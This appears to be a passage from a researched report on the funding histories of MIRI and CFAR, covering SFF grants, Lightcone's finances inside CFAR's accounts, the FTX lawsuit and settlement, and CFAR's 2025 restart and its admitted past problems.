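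However, the same person thought that a failed fundraiser would have made SFF less keen on MIRI in future rounds, so even a gift that changed nothing in 2025 might have had some effect later. In mid-December, a donor could reasonably hope to say "my $1,000 became $2,000", but the final count showed that this was false.

### The gifts of 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. This further complicates the calculations about matching, because the gift is close to what MIRI still lacked on its January count. If the donor was filling the gap, every dollar raised in December, and every dollar SFF matched, reduced what this donor needed to give.

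Shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. The two gifts and the fundraiser together brought MIRI about $16.3 million, of which SFF supplied 10% and Moskovitz 61%. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. Adding the $16.3 million to the $10 million it had expected to hold at the end of 2025 gives about $26 million, enough for more than three years of spending at $8 million a year.

Moskovitz's gift went to MIRI directly, outside the S-process. When he joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's 2026 round, neither of them made a direct grant to MIRI. A grant would have been odd after the funding MIRI received that spring, so its absence from SFF's list is weak evidence of what the recommenders thought of MIRI's work. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but its news page, MIRI Updates, showed no new fundraiser by September, and it appears to have announced none for December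 either.

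## How much did CFAR depend on SFF, and why did the support fall away?

CFAR relied on SFF far more than MIRI did, but only briefly. In 2019 and 2020, SFF's direct support equaled about a sixth of what CFAR spent on its own work. In 2021, a single grant of $1,207,000 may have equaled nearly all such spending that year. The share was still over a third in 2022, but SFF recommended nothing for CFAR in the next three years.

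Amounts are in thousands of dollars. "Own spending" leaves out LessWrong and Lightcone as far as the records allow.

| Year | SFF's direct support | All spending in CFAR's accounts | CFAR's own spending | SFF's share of own spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 260 | 2,171 | about 1,700 | 15% |
| 2020 | 254 | 1,967 | about 1,520 | 17% |
| 2021 | 1,207 | 3,692 | 1,280 or more | 33% to 94% |
| 2022 | 450 | 10,164 | about 1,190 | 38% |
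| 2023 | 0 | 9,407 | unknown | 0% |
| 2024 | 0 | 10,155 | about 1,490 | 0% |
| 2025 | 0 | unknown | unknown | 0% |

The 2019 estimate comes from CFAR's *Financial Overview* (2019), which excludes LessWrong and two summer programs. CFAR had spent about $1.4 million by November 1, which works out to roughly $1.7 million for the full year at the same rate. For 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024, CFAR's own spending is the total in its tax return minus spending on its largest sponsored program. ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality* gives the 2023 total but doesn't divide it by program.

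The range for 2021 is wide because CFAR reported LessWrong, a research center and its own staff's research as a single item of $2,412,561. Most of that was probably Lightcone's, so the share is likely closer to 94% than to 33%.

The table also lists each grant under the year in the round's name, but CFAR may have received or spent the money later. For example, some of the $450,000 from the second round of 2022 could have paid for work in 2023.

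The overview suggests that CFAR was expecting a $50,000 grant from Tallinn in the last round of 2019, which SFF's list omits. That December CFAR expected $575,000 in grants, including $375,000 from Open Philanthropy. The other $200,000 equals the $150,000 in SFF's list plus Tallinn's $50,000. If CFAR did receive his grant, SFF's share for 2019 rises to 18%.

### Lightcone in CFAR's accounts

LessWrong accounted for 23% of CFAR's spending in its 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The combined research item accounted for 65% in the 2021 return, and the largest program, almost certainly Lightcone, accounted for 88% in the 2022 return. In 2022, CFAR bought the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, for Lightcone's use, and CFAR's total assets rose from $4.4 million to $26.1 million.

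CFAR's revenue grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 even though its regular workshops had stopped, so total revenue is a poor measure of how well the organization was doing.

The same mistake makes CFAR look more dependent on SFF than it was. In 2021 SFF recommended $3,142,000 for CFAR's accounts, equal to 72% of the $4,364,119 in contributions that CFAR reported. Only $1,207,000 of the recommended money, or 38%, was for CFAR itself.

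Lightcone's separation from CFAR took time. By SFF's main 2024 round, Lightcone had its own charity to receive grants, but at the end of that year CFAR still had $22.0 million in property and $20.8 million in mortgages on its books, according to Siviq's *Center for Applied Rationality*, a copy of the 2024 return. CFAR's 2026 budget includes only one property, its own workshop venue.

### The other funders

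Tallinn's money probably mattered to CFAR before SFF made any grants. BERI, whose grants program he funded, supplied half of the $2.2 million CFAR received in 2018. That included $800,000 for the down payment on a permanent venue in Bodega Bay, California.

Open Philanthropy gave CFAR about $500,000 a year from 2016 to 2019. This included a two-year grant of $1 million, described in *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy mainly hoped that the workshops would draw talented people toward effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and then into more useful careers. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2020) gives the same reason for Open Philanthropy's $375,000 grant in February 2020. By then, Open Philanthropy had decided to end general support, and CFAR described the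 money as a partial exit grant.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $700,000 to CFAR over two years for SPARC, a summer program that CFAR housed but that raised and managed its own funds. The grant therefore does not show that Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about CFAR.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave CFAR $150,000 in 2019 and recommended another $150,000, which an anonymous donor supplied. The $300,000 total exceeded the $260,000 that SFF gave CFAR that year.

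CFAR also charged for workshops, and the fees made up 16% of its income in the first eleven months of 2019. In its 2020 return, CFAR reported $482,553 in revenue from its main workshops, nearly twice the amount SFF recommended for it in grants that year. The figure for 2021 was $6,505.

At the end of 2019 CFAR had about a year's money left and was looking for new donors to avoid major cuts. It planned to ask SFF for $225,000 a year. SFF recommended $254,000 in 2020, slightly more than that but only about half of what Open Philanthropy had been giving. The 2021 grant was nearly five times the 2020 total. It would have covered ten months at the $115,000 a month that CFAR had expected to spend in 2020, when it still planned a normal year of workshops.

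### The FTX claim

Housing Lightcone also exposed CFAR to a lawsuit. In 2022 Lightcone received about $4 million in grants, through CFAR, from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. The people running the bankrupt company then tried to recover money for its creditors. Keely (2023) reported in *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11* that FTX had asked the court for CFAR's records. FTX sued CFAR, Lightcone and others on May 13, 2024 (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024).

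Accounts of the amount differ. Habryka put it at about $4 million in grants and a $1 million deposit toward the hotel purchase, and said Lightcone had never owned the deposit. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reports a $2 million grant and 14 transfers totaling $2.9 million, plus the deposit. Protos may have counted the deposit twice, since the grant and transfers add up to $4.9 million, close to Habryka's total with the deposit included.

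Habryka said that Lightcone had spent nearly all of the grant money before FTX collapsed. Lightcone offered to settle for about $700,000, a large part of what it had left, and FTX refused without making a counteroffer. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why Lightcone had not returned money that might have come from fraud, as two other charities had done with everything they received in 2022. Habryka answered that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023. He admitted that he had followed lawyers' advice to ignore some of FTX's messages, and had come to think that doing so was a mistake.

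In 2023 he also asked Lightcone's two biggest funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused. SFF made a grant but didn't say whether it was for that purpose, and by his account the money barely covered what Lightcone already owed. So some of the $2.2 million that SFF recommended through CFAR in 2023 went toward Lightcone's debts.

CFAR's 2024 return includes $1,920,000 in "legal settlement expenses". It doesn't name the payee, but the FTX suit is by far the most likely explanation. If that is right, FTX recovered about two-fifths of $4.9 million. The settlement accounts for half of the fall in CFAR's net assets that year, from $4.4 million to $0.6 million.

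### From regular workshops to a restart

By late 2025, about 1,900 people had attended a CFAR program of at least four and a half days, counting repeat visitors more than once. CFAR's president, Anna Salamon, gives this figure in a fundraising appeal, *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025). She writes that in 2020 she changed her mind about what sort of organization could do any good. She came to believe that CFAR should not ask people for large sacrifices unless they could judge for themselves whether the results were worth it.

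CFAR kept operating. In 2021 it reported spending $809,598 on "main workshops", although they brought in almost no revenue, so the category evidently covers more than running them. In autumn 2022 it held four free workshops in the Czech Republic. Regular workshops didn't resume until 2025, when CFAR ran a very small pilot at a summer camp and then a full workshop in November.

About two-thirds of the new workshop is old material. The rest is meant to help people apply the techniques without overriding their own judgment. Instructors used to work full-time but now work a few hours a week, partly for their own well-being and partly so that CFAR can shut down without taking away anyone's livelihood.

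The new CFAR is small. In late 2025 it had $129,000, enough for about four months, and wanted another $200,000 to get comfortably through 2026. The November workshop had lost $28,400, and CFAR expected to lose about $130,600 on four more workshops in 2026. Including those losses, administration, curriculum work and the venue's net cost, it needed roughly $250,000 to $280,000 for the year beyond its income from guests and renters.

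### Did the workshops bring people into AI safety?

Most of CFAR's donations before 2020 came from people worried about AI. Salamon writes that they gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, or because they thought it would otherwise help with AI risk. As evidence that CFAR did help, she mentions guests who moved to the San Francisco area to work at MIRI and others who helped found the Future of Life Institute.

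MIRI's payments are better evidence. In December 2019 it owed CFAR about $215,000 for a workshop series for computer scientists and a summer fellows program. MIRI evidently thought these were worth paying for, although it was close to CFAR and so hardly a detached customer.

Neither kind of evidence shows how many of these people would have gone into AI safety anyway. CFAR attracted people who already cared about rationality or effective altruism, and Salamon paid most attention to those who seemed likely to do good AI safety work. Even if the workshops had no effect, many of their alumni would probably have ended up in the field. Comparing alumni with similar applicants who never attended would be much more informative than listing successful alumni.

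CFAR acknowledges that it hasn't tested most of its material in randomized trials. Salamon writes that it likes data but is also willing to act on intuition. That is a reasonable way to develop a class, but it gives donors little evidence beyond testimonials.

Another question is what CFAR offers that other programs don't. A commenter who attended a joint MIRI and CFAR workshop in 2018 had come to think that emotional blocks cause most bad decisions, and listed seven other programs that try to remove them. Salamon replied that CFAR also works on how to tell which habits of thought lead to true beliefs. Another commenter was pleased that the new workshops kept most of the old content, and felt more confident recommending them as a result.

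### Recruitment, conduct and culture

Salamon largely concedes that CFAR offered training in clear thinking while it was really looking for recruits. She was frightened about AI "all the time" and came to the workshops partly to make progress on it. She was most interested in guests who might work on AI safety, followed by those who might donate or organize the community. She says she was too tired to take much interest in anyone else.

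Many of the guests came because they wanted to be better effective altruists, and some of the staff wanted the same for them, so the guests weren't necessarily deceived. But Salamon also describes withholding information about how CFAR worked so that people could not criticize its plans. This may be the most troubling admission for a donor, because outside criticism matters most when nobody is measuring the results.

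Many of the staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and Salamon compares the damage to their relationships to what happens in traveling bands. She regrets some of the ways the staff used CFAR's techniques on each other, especially to push a colleague to do more for a project. She also worries that guests who learned to defer to instructors about strange mental exercises might later defer to a cult leader, and says she speaks from experience.

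In 2018, people accused a CFAR alumnus of serious harm. In its January 2019 newsletter, CFAR said it had been working to understand what mistakes it had made in the case and how to reduce such risks.

Not everyone wanted the workshops back. Duncan Sabien worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, was its curriculum director for much of that time, and wrote its handbook. Salamon reports that he spoke against CFAR "in strong terms" when it announced its return, and that several old friends and colleagues had quieter doubts. A sizable majority of the people she heard from were enthusiastic, including two former instructors, but people who write to CFAR's president about its return are not a random sample of those who dealt with it.

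Salamon believes CFAR has probably solved the problem that bothered her most, its habit of trying to do something "to" its guests. At the November workshop she felt relaxed around the guests, and another instructor reported liking them for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. The most popular activity was taking turns helping each other with whatever they chose. Similar exercises had left many earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked.

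These are good signs, but they are based on one full workshop and a tiny pilot, and were reported mostly by the people who ran them. Her admissions are more convincing than her reassurances because they made it harder to raise money. She also disclosed that CFAR might bring back Michael "Valentine" Smith, a co-founder whom it had publicly barred from staff and volunteer roles seven years earlier. She disclosed this in a fundraising appeal so that anyone who objected could decline to give.

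### The $1,207,000 and the $5,000

SFF lists the purpose of CFAR's grants only as general support, which doesn't explain the size of the largest or the smallest. The 2021 grant is the more surprising of the two because it came after CFAR had stopped its regular workshops, so it can't have been payment for a busy program. The recommenders may have been judging CFAR's plans, its past work or something else, and we can't tell which from the amount alone.

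In late 2025 Salamon expected some money from SFF within about a week, probably as a matching pledge. SFF recommended only $5,000, in 2026, which was 2.5% of the $200,000 CFAR was trying to raise. CFAR's smaller plans explain why it could no longer use a grant as large as the one in 2021, but not why the grant was this small.

CFAR's case to donors had also changed. It no longer claims to recruit for AI safety or to work backward from any AI-related goal. Salamon is wary of donors who want a proven way to turn money into saved lives, and would rather have support from people who have benefited from CFAR or want to see this experiment tried. A recommender who cared mainly about AI risk would now have less reason to fund CFAR than in 2019, but that doesn't establish why the 2026 recommendation was so low.

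CFAR could survive for a while without SFF. In an emergency it could sell the Bodega Bay venue, which Salamon thinks would pay for a few years of CFAR at its current size. If the new approach still can't support itself, she plans to close CFAR rather than go back to the old one.
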